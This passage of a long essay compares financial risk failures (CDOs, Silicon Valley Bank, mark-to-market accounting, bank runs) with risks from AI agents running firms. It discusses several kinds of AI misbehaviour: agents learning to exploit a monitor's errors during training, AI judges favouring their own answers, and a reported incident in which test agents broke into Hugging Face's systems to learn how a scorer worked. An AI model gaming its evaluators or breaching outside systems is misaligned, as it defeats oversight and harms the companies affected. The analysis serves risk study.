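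Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good, because each score contains some luck. If the scores of identical models have a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of two will be about 6 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 20 points too high. Singh and colleagues checked this on the real leaderboard by submitting the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

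Many of these researchers worked for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticised and had its own models on the leaderboard. The comparison of identical copies also used only one pair, and the margins of error on their scores overlapped. But the statistical argument doesn't depend on either point, because the highest of several noisy scores is too high on average, whoever collects them.

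If a developer tests several private versions of a model and publishes only the best score, that score will be too high even if the voters are independent, unpaid and unaware of which model they are judging. Singh and colleagues recommended that the leaderboard permanently publish every score, including those of private versions. Bolton and colleagues recommended much the same for credit ratings.

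Selective testing could hide tail risk as well as inflate scores. Suppose a company tests ten versions of a purchasing agent in a simulation where each has a 20% chance of causing a stoppage. If the outcomes are independent, about eight of the ten will finish without a stoppage, and the company can publish just one of those results. A customer who saw only that result might think the risk was close to zero, while one who knew about all ten tests would estimate it at about 20%.

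### Learning what the evaluator accepts

A developer who trains a system to earn better verdicts from an evaluator rewards it both for improving its work and for finding the evaluator's mistakes. Suppose a monitor reviews purchasing plans and wrongly approves 1 harmful plan in 100. If an agent in training tries 200 harmful plans, and the monitor's errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. Training then makes the agent propose more plans like the ones that got through, so the monitor will catch less than 99% of the trained agent's harmful plans.

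The closest financial parallel to training an AI against an evaluator is the CDO designer who had free access to the rating agency's software and could search for designs that would rate well. But a person ran that search and could have recognised that a design met the rating criteria while defeating their purpose. Training can run the search automatically, over far more attempts, without anyone deciding to exploit the evaluator. Changing how the evaluator is paid, as the Gujarat trial did, doesn't help with this problem, because the evaluator is already honest.

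Singh and colleagues measured a mild version of the effect by training a model on different mixtures of data. As the share of data from Chatbot Arena rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from similar questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its results on other tasks improved little. The model had become better at what this kind of evaluation rewards, but someone who saw only the ArenaHard score would have thought it had become much better in general. Practising for a test isn't cheating, though, and Arena users may well have preferred the answers of the model trained on Arena data.

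A more alarming case came in July 2026, when AI agents in an OpenAI test of hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that hundreds of agents had joined the attack. It concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked, and less to steal the answers. If that is right, they were after something more useful than the answers, because understanding the scorer would help them work out what it will accept on any task, not just on one set of questions.

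METR's conclusion about the agents' purpose is an interpretation of their behaviour and reasoning, and a hacking test gives agents unusual tools and encouragement. A business agent could learn about its evaluator far less conspicuously, using only the replies to its own reports. The purchasing agent might find that the finance director questions any late delivery but never asks about backup suppliers.

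### AI models as judges

Many evaluators are now AI models, because people can't read everything AI systems produce. An AI judge has no fee to lose, but it may give higher scores to work that resembles its own.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, tested this with eight recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. Each model answered 620 questions that American doctors had asked in their work. Each then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told which model had written which. The researchers measured bias by comparing how different judges ranked the same answer:

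bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the answer's own author

If the other judges rank an answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it second, the bias is 3 places. Measuring bias this way avoids penalising a model for writing good answers. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of the competing ones, but the other judges also ranked them first overall, so its bias was only about 1 place.

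All eight models favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places, ranging from 0.32 for a small Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Revealing each answer's author to the judges reduced the average by less than a tenth of a place, so the bias seems to come more from style or reasoning than from knowing the author. Removing the list of scoring criteria made little difference. In simulated consultations with patients, the bias was about half as large.

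These results show that judges disagree in a predictable direction, but not which of them is right. A review by doctors was still incomplete, and a model's higher scores for its own answers could in principle reflect real merits that other judges miss. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by using tasks where a program can check whether an answer meets each requirement. When an answer failed the check, some judges were over 50% more likely to pass it if it was their own. Using several judges reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

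A firm might respond by choosing a different model as the judge. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie et al., 2026) tested judges only on other models' answers, including some from the judge's own family. Judges supported a family's answers 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more when they belonged to that family. Their own family's text was also more predictable to them, which statistically accounted for 61% of the preference. The models were all openly available and old by 2026 standards.

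Evidence on model families is mixed. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges favoured models from their own family but Llama and Mistral judges did not, and one Llama model marked its own answers down. Even a judge from another family may have a hidden connection to the model it judges. Developers often train one model on text written by another, and *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that judges favour models trained on text that the judge or a related model wrote. A buyer would struggle to discover such a connection because it depends on how the developer made its training data.

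In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, with people supervising. Anthropic disclosed that its own models had rated the work. A bias like the one Ansari and colleagues found could inflate the figure if Claude gives too much credit to work that looks like its own. The bias would be less likely to explain the whole rise, unless it also grew a great deal in those six months. Outside researchers could test for this bias by having people and other companies' models rate a random sample of the same work.

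None of these experiments asked judges to assess a rare loss, but they matter for AI-run business because an agent can learn to exploit a judge's predictable preferences. Ansari and colleagues found that doubling the length of a medical answer was associated with a rise of 1.31 places in the ranking. Awuni and colleagues found that judges changed their choice in 55.4% of comparisons when the same two answers appeared in the opposite order. If an AI judge's ratings decide which purchasing plans go ahead, an agent could learn to write longer plans or list its preferred option first without making any plan safer. A judge may also share the agent's blind spots, but that problem would remain even if the judge were impartial.

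### Who would choose and pay for AI audits

The Gujarat trial is useful for comparing proposals for auditing AI developers. It changed who chose the auditors, who paid them and who checked their work, and it relied on a regulator that could punish the factories.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on AI. According to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, although Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee it. If each company hires its own auditor, as companies usually do for their accounts, it will choose and pay the people who judge it. Factories in Gujarat did the same before the trial,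 but they also faced legal penalties.

Developers have also promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed this arrangement, and Anthropic committed to it whatever its competitors did. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match this. An embedded evaluator could see far more than Apollo saw in three days, including tests that the company decides not to publish, which makes the idea a promising answer to selective testing. It does less to reduce evaluators' dependence on the developer, because a developer that invites them in voluntarily can also ask them to leave. Evaluators who work alongside a team for months may also come to share its views. Assigning evaluators at random and paying them from a common fund would reduce both dangers.

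State rules on AI auditing, such as Illinois's SB 315 and California's AB 1405, raise the same questions. Unlike a pledge, a statute can force an unwilling developer to accept an audit. AB 1405 centres on a registry of AI auditors, which can keep out unqualified people and make those who do bad work easier to trace. But Gujarat's auditors were already certified when they reported 93% of factories as within the particle limit. A registry would probably achieve little if developers could still choose the most lenient auditor on it and pay that auditor directly.

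Copying the whole Gujarat package would be harder for AI. The trial could draw on dozens of audit firms doing a standard job, but few organisations can test the most advanced models. A developer may also have good reasons not to give its secrets to an auditor chosen at random. Pollution has an agreed unit and a legal limit, so two people could measure it and compare their readings. Auditors have no comparable measure of the chance that an AI agent will cause a rare disaster.

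Auditors' work should be easier to check for AI models than for pollution, because pollution can change between visits, while a developer can keep an exact copy of the model that an auditor tested. A second team could repeat a random fifth of the tests on that copy and compare the results. This would expose an auditor who skipped tests or reported them falsely, but not a model that had learned to pass those tests, because it would pass them again. To catch such a model, the second team would also need tests that neither the developer nor the model had seen.

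## Many agents built on the same model can fail together

An auditor who tests one firm's purchasing agent thoroughly can still miss a danger that arises only when many firms use the same agent. If the agents share a weakness, they may all cause losses at once, which is called a correlated failure. Finance had one in 2008, when loans that investors had treated as nearly independent went bad together.

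### Why the losses of 2008 exceeded the models' estimates

The top tranche of a CDO takes losses last, so its safety depends on how likely the loans in the pool are to default together. Before the crisis, many investors and rating agencies assumed that mortgage defaults in Ohio and Florida would be largely unrelated. Then house prices fell across most of the United States, and borrowers in both states defaulted.

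A hypothetical example shows how much the assumption of independent defaults matters. Suppose a pool holds 100 loans, each with a 5% chance of defaulting in a given year, and the top tranche loses money if more than 20 default. If defaults are independent, the chance of that loss is about 1 in 50 million.

Now suppose a housing slump happens in one year out of ten. Each loan has a 2% chance of defaulting in a normal year and a 32% chance in a slump, so the average is still 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 32% = 5%. In a slump, more than 20 loans will almost certainly default. The top tranche now loses money about once every ten years, although no single loan is riskier than before.

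A general formula shows why adding more loans doesn't solve the problem. Let s² be the variance of each loan's result, a measure of how far it tends to stray from its average. Let r be the correlation between any two results, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The variance of the average of n results combines n individual variances with n(n − 1) terms for the pairs:

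variance of the average = (n × s² + n(n − 1) × r × s²) / n² = s² × (r + (1 − r)/n)

With 100 independent loans, the variance is 0.01s². If the loans have a correlation of 0.3 with each other, it rises to about 0.31s², 31 times as much. Adding loans shrinks only the second term, so the variance never falls below 0.3s². In the invented pool, the slump creates a correlation of only about 0.17.

Bankers knew about this effect before the crisis. Researchers published the model behind international bank capital rules in 2002 and 2003. As *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) describes it, a borrower defaults when a combination of its own bad luck and a factor common to all borrowers crosses a threshold.

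The correlation is hard to estimate from calm years. In the invented pool, a lender has a 35% chance of going ten years without a slump, during which about 2% of loans would default each year with no sign of a link between them. A clean record can therefore hide both the size of risks and the correlation between them.

### Ten firms with the same purchasing agent

Suppose ten manufacturers use the same purchasing agent, and each has a 2% chance of a stoppage in any quarter. If the stoppages are independent, the chance that all ten stop in the same quarter is 0.02^10, or about 1 in 100 million billion. But each firm's agent may have compared the same prices and dropped the same backup supplier. If a fire at the one remaining supplier is the only possible cause of a stoppage, the chance that all ten stop together is 2%.

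Even if the shared cause accounted for only a tenth of each firm's risk, the chance that all ten would stop together in a given quarter would still be about 0.2%.

No firm could detect the difference from its own record, because its risk is 2% a quarter either way. Someone who watched all ten firms might even be misled, because a single shared cause is more dangerous but more likely to leave a clean record. The chance of seeing at least one stoppage in three years, which would warn the other firms, is about 91% if stoppages are independent but only about 22% if they share a single cause.

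AI agents could become correlated in several ways, most of which have some parallel in finance:

- **The same base model.** Copies of one model share its faults. Lenders that use the same risk model also share its errors, but their staff can overrule it in different ways.
- **Similar training.** Different developers train their models on overlapping text with similar methods. Fund managers who studied the same textbooks are a looser parallel.
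- **The same information, tools or suppliers.** Agents may read the same false news report or depend on one data centre. Banks that lend in the same housing market are similarly exposed to one event.
- **Reactions to each other.** One agent's decision to leave can give the next a reason to leave. This has an exact financial parallel in a bank run, in which depositors withdraw because they expect others to.

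### When agents react to each other

*Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), an article published by the European Central Bank, compares how two kinds of AI behave when a run on a fund is possible. *Ex Machina*, also by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, gives a fuller account. Fifty investors owned shares in a simulated fund, and 30 of them could either redeem their shares for 1 each or stay invested. The fund had to sell assets worth 1.25 to raise 1 in cash, so each redemption hurt the investors who stayed.

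The payoff from staying also depended on the strength of the economy, on a scale from 0 to 1. At a strength of 0.6, staying paid 1.20 if nobody else redeemed, but only about 0.79 if the other 29 all did. Everyone did better to redeem below 0.5 and to stay above about 0.77. In between, the best choice depended on what the others did.

One group of investors used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning that keeps a running estimate of what each choice pays:

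new estimate = 0.9 × old estimate + 0.1 × latest payoff

After 500,000 rounds of practice, these programs all redeemed when the economy's strength was below about 0.56 and all stayed when it was above that.

Anand and colleagues then added a risk that the fund would default and pay nothing, while keeping its average payoff the same. The programs now redeemed almost every time, even when staying would have paid more no matter what the others did. The researchers call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat burned by a hot stove will avoid cold ones too. Suppose a program correctly values staying at 1.20. Two defaults in a row lower its estimate to 0.97, below the certain payoff of 1 from redeeming, so it redeems and learns nothing more about staying. The programs also experimented less as training went on, so they seldom corrected the mistake.

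The programs experienced the losses during training and became too cautious, which is almost the reverse of what happened at LJM, where investors had seen no large loss since the fund opened. But the programs all became cautious together, and this caused a run on a sound fund.

The other group was 30 separate copies of DeepSeek's R1, a language model. The default risk barely affected their decisions. They never redeemed when the economy was strong, but in the middle range they split, because some expected the others to stay and some didn't. All 30 received identical prompts with the randomness setting at zero. Sharing a model therefore doesn't guarantee that agents will act alike, at least when a decision is finely balanced.

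In another version, each copy received its own slightly inaccurate estimate of the economy's strength. All the copies reasoned the same way and redeemed if their estimate was below a cut-off. At a true strength of 0.55, 16 redeemed and 14 stayed because their estimates differed. Agents that think alike may still act differently if they have different information.

Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, found language models much more prone to runs. They tested seven recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, in three simulations:

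- **Bank run.** Fifteen depositors decide over 12 rounds whether to withdraw. The bank can pay everyone with interest if they all stay.
- **Debt rollover.** Eight lenders decide in turn whether to demand repayment from a borrower whose assets haven't yet matured.
- **Crowdfunding.** Fifteen backers decide whether to pledge money to a project that needs 14 pledges.

The bank failed in 77% of runs and the borrower in 83%, although nobody had told the agents to cause trouble. The crowdfunding project failed in only 23%, probably because an agent that waited didn't damage it for the others.

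Fu and colleagues then tried three ways for agents to commit to staying or pledging. In the first, the bank, borrower or project founder paid agents to commit. In the second, the same party asked them to sign an agreement without paying them. In the third, the depositors, lenders or backers formed their own coalition. The table shows how many of 35 runs succeeded in each case.

| Simulation | No commitments | Paid commitments | Unpaid agreements | Coalitions |
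|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank run | 8 | 19 | 25 | 26 |
| Debt rollover | 6 | 18 | 22 | 20 |
| Crowdfunding | 27 | 34 | 30 | 30 |

Payment worked less well than the unpaid methods in the bank and debt simulations, partly because the promised payments added to what the bank or borrower owed. Early commitments seemed to matter most. When agents committed more than 45% of the money in the first three rounds, 82% of runs succeeded, compared with 37% when they committed 10% or less. Some of this gap may exist because agents already inclined to stay were also more willing to commit. The simulation also enforced the rules of every commitment automatically, which real contracts can't do.

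The failure rates depend on how the simulation worked. Each agent reported a probability of withdrawing, and the program drew its action at random. An agent that reported 10% every round would have a 72% chance of leaving within 12 rounds. According to the study's figures, the bank becomes insolvent once depositors have withdrawn about 57% of the money. If all 15 agents reported 10% every round, the bank would typically become insolvent around round eight. The reported probabilities actually rose towards 53%, so mild caution doesn't explain all the failures. But the prompt also reminded depositors that heavy withdrawals may be a sign of danger. Letting agents choose their actions directly would be a useful check, which Fu and colleagues left for later work.

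The two studies disagree less than their headline results suggest. Fu and colleagues chose conditions in which either outcome was possible, much like the middle range where copies of R1 split. R1 made a single decision, whereas the depositors saw earlier withdrawals and could respond, so a split in round one could grow into a bank run by round five. The studies also used different models and prompts. Neither mixed models within a trial, so they show how copies of one model behave together, but not whether a mixed group would have done better.

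### When agents make the same mistakes

Models may also err in the same direction without reacting to each other. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models as traders in 64 invented market situations. It removed the part of each trade that the gap between the market price and the true value could explain, then compared what remained for all 21 pairs of models.

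The remaining parts had an average correlation of nearly 0.5. By the formula above, even an unlimited number of such models would remove only about half the variance of a single model's leftover trades. The correlation was higher between more capable models, as judged by a general knowledge test and Chatbot Arena. Having the same developer made no significant difference.

This finding is preliminary. The 21 pairs came from only seven models, so they aren't independent. No developer had more than two models in the study, so this is a weak test of whether models from the same developer are more alike. The result also doesn't quite establish the claim in the paper's title. The lowest possible variance is r × s², and a better model could have a higher r but make smaller errors, which would lower s², so the minimum could fall even as r rises. Ross and colleagues acknowledge this, but their statistical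 test of capability covered only the correlation.

Their market simulation showed that agreement can be useful. Traders pushed the price of a share up or down while its true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. For each of the three language models tested, the price followed the true value more closely as copies of the model replaced traders who bought and sold at random.

The researchers then gave every trader eight comments per round claiming that the value estimate it had received was 25% to 30% too high. When all the traders were language models, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as when all were random traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction 42% of the time, compared with 100% when the comments were mixed.

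The comments also contained instructions for the traders to act on the lower value, and none contradicted this. The experiment therefore shows how much damage a shared false belief can do, but not how easily agents would acquire one. A false report that a supplier was about to fail could have a similar effect among purchasing agents if they all cancelled their orders and the supplier then did fail.

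That possibility matters in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (Meng and Chen, 2026). In its model, correlated errors alone make prices more volatile but don't amplify a crisis. Amplification also requires predictions to affect the thing they predict, as when traders expect a company to fail and this makes its loans more expensive. If r here stands for the combined strength of AI adoption, correlation and this feedback, relative to the effect of trades on prices, the model multiplies losses by:

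1 / (1 − r)

Meng and Chen estimated that r is between 0.15 and 0.35, using American investment managers' reported holdings from 2013 to 2024. This would make extreme losses 18% to 54% larger. But the estimate is much less certain than the formula may make it look, because they inferred the strength of the feedback from how long prices stayed away from fundamental values, which can happen for reasons unrelated to AI.

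### Correlated failures outside the laboratory

Correlated failures have happened without AI. Fu and colleagues note that in March 2023, depositors asked to withdraw more than $40 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in a single day. Ross and colleagues point to the flash crash of 2010, when trading programs with similar rules briefly wiped out nearly $1 trillion of market value. Meng and Chen cite the 12.4% fall in Japan's Nikkei share index on one day in August 2024 as an example of algorithms reacting together, but it doesn't show how much of the selling came from AI.

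Shared software can make many users fail at once, even when their decisions are unrelated. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed millions of Windows computers, disrupting airlines and hospitals worldwide. A firm that rents an AI model faces a similar risk whenever the developer changes the model or the service goes down. Firms would notice an outage, but an update that made every purchasing agent slightly more willing to drop backup suppliers could go unnoticed until a fire at one supplier left buyers without a replacement.

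The July attack on Hugging Face, which hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined, is closer to a correlated failure in the agents' own choices. It shows that many agents can misbehave together in one test, but it is weaker evidence about agents that work for separate firms with different instructions and information.

### Whether a mixture of models would help

The obvious remedy is for firms to use different models. Ross and colleagues divide the part of a trade that the price gap doesn't explain into three sources: the model's family, circumstances that every agent shares, and chance differences between agents. Mixing models reduces only the first. Suppose these sources account for 30%, 20% and 50% of the variance. Two agents from the same family then have a correlation of 0.5, and two from different families have a correlation of 0.2. For ten firms, the variance of the average is:

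- **One family:** s² × (0.5 + 0.5/10) = 0.55s²
- **Ten families:** s² × (0.2 + 0.8/10) = 0.28s²

With these invented numbers, using ten families halves the variance, but shared circumstances still prevent it from falling below 0.2s².

The models behaved very differently in the bank and debt simulations, which gives some reason to expect a benefit from using several. Without commitments, DeepSeek's model survived all five bank runs but failed all five debt rollovers. Claude Sonnet 5 failed every bank run but succeeded in three of the five debt rollovers. A bank whose depositors used several models might therefore face fewer withdrawals at once, or a few models that withdrew early might start a run that the others joined. Varying the prompts might also help, since R1's split decisions suggest that small differences can matter, but none of these experiments tested this.

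Nagaraj and Lee, economists in the Federal Reserve System writing in a personal capacity, prove a stronger version of the formula's result. They measure risk by expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases. They show that when agents share a model, this loss stays above a fixed level however many agents there are. Dividing agents into separate groups can stop a fault from spreading between groups, but it doesn't lower that level. Lowering it requires preventing the dangerous action or ending the agents' shared dependence on the model. Nagaraj and Lee therefore recommend limiting reliance on any single model before problems occur.

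They also note that even agents using different models can move together if they copy one another more in a crisis. A rule on which models firms may use would not prevent this.

The monograph's broadest claim, that nothing can substitute for prevention when harm is irreversible, depends on the assumption that reviewers can't intercept the harmful action. That may be true of an instant payment that nobody can recall, but a manager can review a decision to drop a supplier before it takes effect, and can often reverse it later. The monograph is preliminary, and its numbers are illustrations that haven't been fitted to real systems.

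Diversity also makes it more likely that at least one firm will stop. If ten firms each have an independent 2% chance of a stoppage in a given quarter, there is an 18% chance that at least one will stop, compared with 2% if a single shared cause would stop all ten. The average number of stoppages is the same, but independent ones are easier to survive because customers can buy from the other nine firms, and those firms can learn from the failure. However, each firm wants the best purchasing agent it can get, and Ross and colleagues point out that it has little reason to choose a worse one to make the whole industry safer.

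Agents built on different models might still all choose the cheapest supplier. Researchers could test this by giving agents from several developers the same price list and counting how often they dropped the same backup supplier. If most did, the firms would need to coordinate their choice of suppliers, because changing models would still leave them all dependent on the same one.

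## Market prices as an early warning of losses

A manufacturer that depends on one supplier may discover how exposed it is only when the supplier's factory burns down. A seller of insurance against market crashes usually finds out sooner, because other people trade the same insurance every day and pay more for it when a crash looks more likely. Under mark-to-market accounting, a firm revalues its holdings at current market prices, usually daily, so losses show before it sells anything. Nobody trades the risk that an AI purchasing agent creates by dropping a backup supplier, so no market price gives early warning of it. Finance often lacks such a warning too, particularly where hidden risk has grown.

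### From a falling index to a demand for cash

Suppose a fund with $100 million sells options that pay out only if a share index is more than 15% below today's level when they expire in six weeks.

1. On Monday the fund collects $2 million in premiums. The options it has sold are also worth $2 million, so the fund is still worth $100 million.
2. On Thursday the index falls 4%. It is still far above the level at which the fund would owe anything, but a crash now looks likelier, and the same options cost $14 million.
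3. That evening the fund revalues what it has sold and books a loss of $12 million.
4. Its broker, who must pay the buyers if the fund can't, demands more collateral. If the fund can't provide it, the broker buys the options back at the new price, and the fund can no longer recover the loss by waiting.

This happens more than five weeks before any payout is due. The options become more expensive because the index has fallen and because traders expect bigger swings. LJM's internal report accounted for both effects.

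Until the options expire, the fund can argue that Thursday's price reflected panic and that its true loss is smaller. It can no longer argue this at settlement, the date when any money owed must be paid in cash, because the index's published closing value determines exactly how much the fund owes, if anything.

Daily revaluation also makes a smooth record harder to fake. Foster and Young's mimic sold 110 million options at about 9.1 cents each to create a 10% return on $100 million. If a scare pushed the price to 20 cents before the options expired, the fund would owe $22 million on paper and be worth $88 million. Investors who saw daily values would see this 12% loss, even if the options later expired worthless and the annual result showed a 10% gain. The blog post *Mark to Market Accounting and the Financial Crisis* (2010) argues that marking to a liquid (easily traded) market makes bets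 with rare, severe losses much less attractive.

LJM's mutual fund, like other American mutual funds, calculated its value every trading day, and investors still gave it money for five years. Traders expected calm in late 2017, so options were cheap. Option prices jumped only once the index was falling, which gave investors days of warning at most. Marking to market can reveal a loss soon after it becomes likely, but does much less to reveal a risk that traders still consider remote.

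### Silicon Valley Bank's bonds

Many financial assets don't get even this much scrutiny. Chicago Booth's *Accounting Reform* explains that under the older method, historical cost, a firm records an asset at its original price and doesn't update it when the market price changes. American rules let a bank treat bonds in much the same way if it intends and is able to hold them until they mature. The reasoning is that a bank that waits will get its money back, whatever happens to the price in the meantime.

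Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups, bought a great many long-term bonds while interest rates were low. When rates rose in 2022, older bonds lost value because new ones paid more. For example, once new ten-year bonds pay 4%, an existing one that pays $1.64 a year on $100 is worth:

1.64/1.04 + 1.64/1.04² + ... + 101.64/1.04^10 ≈ $81

Silicon Valley Bank's held-to-maturity bonds yielded 1.64% on average, according to the Financial Times' *Silicon Valley Bank profit squeeze in tech downturn attracts short sellers* (2023). At the end of 2022, the bank valued them at $91 billion in its accounts, but they would have sold for $76 billion. The unrealised loss of $15 billion was more than the $11.1 billion the bank had earned since 1993, and it had never reported a losing year in that time.

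The loss was also almost as large as the bank's entire capital, which the Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) reports as $15.5 billion. Capital is a bank's assets minus its debts, and it absorbs losses before depositors do. MUFG's *A Closer Look at Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) uses a stricter measure, tangible common equity, which excludes preferred shares and assets such as goodwill. By that measure the group had $11.8 billion, less than the loss.

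Yet the official capital ratio looked healthy. The Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank* puts it at 12% of risk-weighted assets, against an average of 10% for similar large banks. On 1 March 2023, 12 share analysts rated the company a "buy", 11 a "hold" and one a "sell". The credit rating agencies hadn't changed their view since 2015.

The bank disclosed the loss in its financial statements, and the Financial Times wrote about it two weeks before the bank failed. The Federal Reserve's surveillance staff had listed the bank among those with the highest unrealised losses. Its examiners scheduled a review of the interest-rate risk for May 2023, but the bank failed before then. Some investors had noticed, since bets against the shares had been rising since April 2022. But the disclosure didn't oblige anyone to act, whereas a fund must meet a broker's demand for collateral the same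 day or lose its position.

On 8 March the company announced that it had sold $21 billion of other bonds at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise new capital. Flannery and Sorescu (2023) argue in *Partial Effects of Fed Tightening on U.S. Banks' Capital* that the unbooked losses drew attention only when the company tried to issue shares. The next day customers asked to withdraw about $42 billion. The bank had valued its bonds as if it could wait ten years for repayment, although depositors could demand their cash on any day.

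Banks can also partly choose which losses to show. The Congressional Research Service's *Banks’ Unrealized Losses, Part 2* (2023) cites a study that found American banks moved $900 billion of securities into the held-to-maturity category during 2022 and so avoided $175 billion in losses. Banks with less capital, more uninsured deposits and more interest-rate risk were more likely to do this, which weakened the warning where it was most needed.

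Marking its bonds to market might have forced Silicon Valley Bank to act sooner, but it might also have started the run earlier. Jiang, Matvos and colleagues estimate in *Monetary Tightening and U.S. Bank Fragility in 2023* that rising rates cut the market value of American banks' assets by about $2 trillion, or 10% on average. In their model, such a fall can set off a self-fulfilling run even at a bank whose assets are easy to sell. Most banks with unbooked losses survived. Silicon Valley Bank was more exposed because about 94% of its deposits were uninsured, which gave its customers a strong reason to withdraw their money before others did.

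Some assets have no market price. A bank that lends against an office building can't check each evening what the loan would sell for. If the borrower struggles, the bank can extend the loan and avoid recording a default. *Monetary Tightening, Commercial Real Estate Distress, and US Bank Fragility* (Jiang, Matvos and colleagues, 2023) presents evidence that banks had concealed credit losses this way, a practice known as "extend-and-pretend". It was particularly common among banks at greater risk of insolvency and with lenient state supervisors. The loan officer in the earlier example, whose loans go bad in the third year, also makes loans that have no market price.

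### Can marking to market make a crisis worse?

Even an asset with a market price can be hard to value in a panic, when few people are buying. *Marking‐to‐Market* (Plantin, Sapra and Shin, 2008) models how this can lead managers to sell sound assets.

Suppose several banks each hold a loan that will repay $100 if they wait. There are few buyers, so an early seller would get $90, and if most banks sold, the price would fall to $80. A manager whose pay depends on this quarter's accounts must choose whether to sell:

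- **At historical cost,** the loan stays in the accounts at $100 whatever other banks do, so the manager keeps it.
- **At market price,** the manager books $100 if the others keep their loans but $80 if they sell. A manager who expects them to sell will accept $90 now.

If enough managers reason in the second way, the price falls to $80 even though no borrower has missed a payment. The price then reflects what banks expect each other to do, as withdrawals do in a bank run, rather than the condition of the loans. Plantin and colleagues found that the damage is greatest for assets that are long-lived, hard to sell and first in line for repayment, as many bank loans are.

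Historical cost accounting also causes bad decisions in Plantin and colleagues' model. If a loan has risen in value, a manager can't report the gain without selling the loan, and may accept a poor price to do so. Plantin and colleagues therefore weigh these distortions against those caused by market prices, and don't argue for using historical cost everywhere.

*Called to account*, an article on Risk.net, describes a spiral that critics of market-price accounting suspected during the 2008 crisis, in which falling prices led to demands for collateral, forcing funds to sell, which pushed prices down again. Defenders of market-price accounting replied that the market price was what a fund would get for its assets if it collapsed that day. Min, in *Keep Marking to Market*, reports that America's accounting standard-setter, under heavy political pressure, proposed rules that would make it easier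 for banks to avoid recognising losses.

Laux and Leuz (2009) concluded in *Did Fair-Value Accounting Contribute to the Financial Crisis?* that fair-value accounting, the broader name for valuing assets at what they would sell for, probably didn't add to the crisis in a major way. Some markets may have had fire sales, but there was little sign that the accounting had caused them. Banks didn't seem to have written their assets down too far either, and if anything, the evidence suggested that the values were still too high. One reason, according to a blog's summary of the paper, *Did fair-value accounting contribute to the financial crisis?* (2012), is that fair values had only a limited effect on banks' income and regulatory capital, except at a few banks with large trading businesses. A later review from the Leibniz Institute for Financial Research, *What the financial crisis teaches us*,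 reaches the same conclusion, although it draws partly on Laux and Leuz's own work.

These findings don't refute the model, which describes what can happen if market values strongly influence managers. In 2008, market values apparently had too little influence at most banks for the effect to be large. Lenders can also demand collateral whatever accounting method the borrower uses, so abolishing fair-value accounting wouldn't have stopped the forced sales that lenders caused.

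The danger described in the model would still matter to a firm that built a daily risk price for its AI agents. A purchasing agent required to keep that price low might buy expensive emergency stock after every rumour about a supplier, then sell it at a loss a week later.

### Signals that AI-run firms already get

A firm run largely by AI agents still has to pay its suppliers and staff in cash. If its agents send the wrong goods, customers complain and stop ordering. If its shares trade on an exchange, investors can sell as soon as they expect trouble. These signals can reveal ordinary incompetence quickly, as they did in Anthropic's first shop.

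Market prices are a much weaker warning of the purchasing agent's hidden risk. Investors see the firm's total costs but not its supplier list, so dropping backup suppliers would at first look like good management and might raise the share price. Disclosing the list might not help much, since most analysts weren't alarmed by the losses that Silicon Valley Bank disclosed.

A firm's accounts may never show the harm it does to people outside it. For example, an AI sales agent might talk elderly customers into insurance they don't need. The firm's revenue, cash flow and share price would all rise, and the customers may never realise their loss. No market would correct this unless customers found out, a court awarded damages or a regulator stepped in. Finance has the same gap, because a bank's accounts don't include the cost to a family of a loan the bank should never have made. AI-run activity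 could widen the gap if agents take over more work whose main effects have no price.

### Substitutes for a missing price

A firm can look for other numbers that change before a loss occurs. Each of the four below would help the purchasing agent's employer, but each can also be misleading.

A near miss is an event that could have caused a loss but didn't, such as a delivery that arrives when the factory has one day's parts left, or Andon's conference supplies arriving just in time. Near misses are useful because they are more common than disasters. If a plant without backups has a 20% chance of a near miss each quarter, and near misses are independent, the chance of 14 quarters without one is 0.8^14, or about 4%. After three and a half years without a near miss, the employer could therefore rule out this level of risk with 95% confidence. This would take about 37 years if it counted only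 stoppages.

Counting near misses works only if they have the same causes as stoppages. Late deliveries are a sign that a supplier is short of staff or cash, but a fire may come without warning. The count is also easy to manipulate. An agent that loses points for near misses could stop recording them, or define "one day's parts" more generously. Even without manipulation, the count may rise because people have become better at reporting.

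**Insurance premiums.** An insurer could put a price on the stoppage itself. Before adding its own costs and profit, a fair premium is:

chance of stoppage × cost of stoppage = 0.02 × 300% = 6% of the quarterly bill

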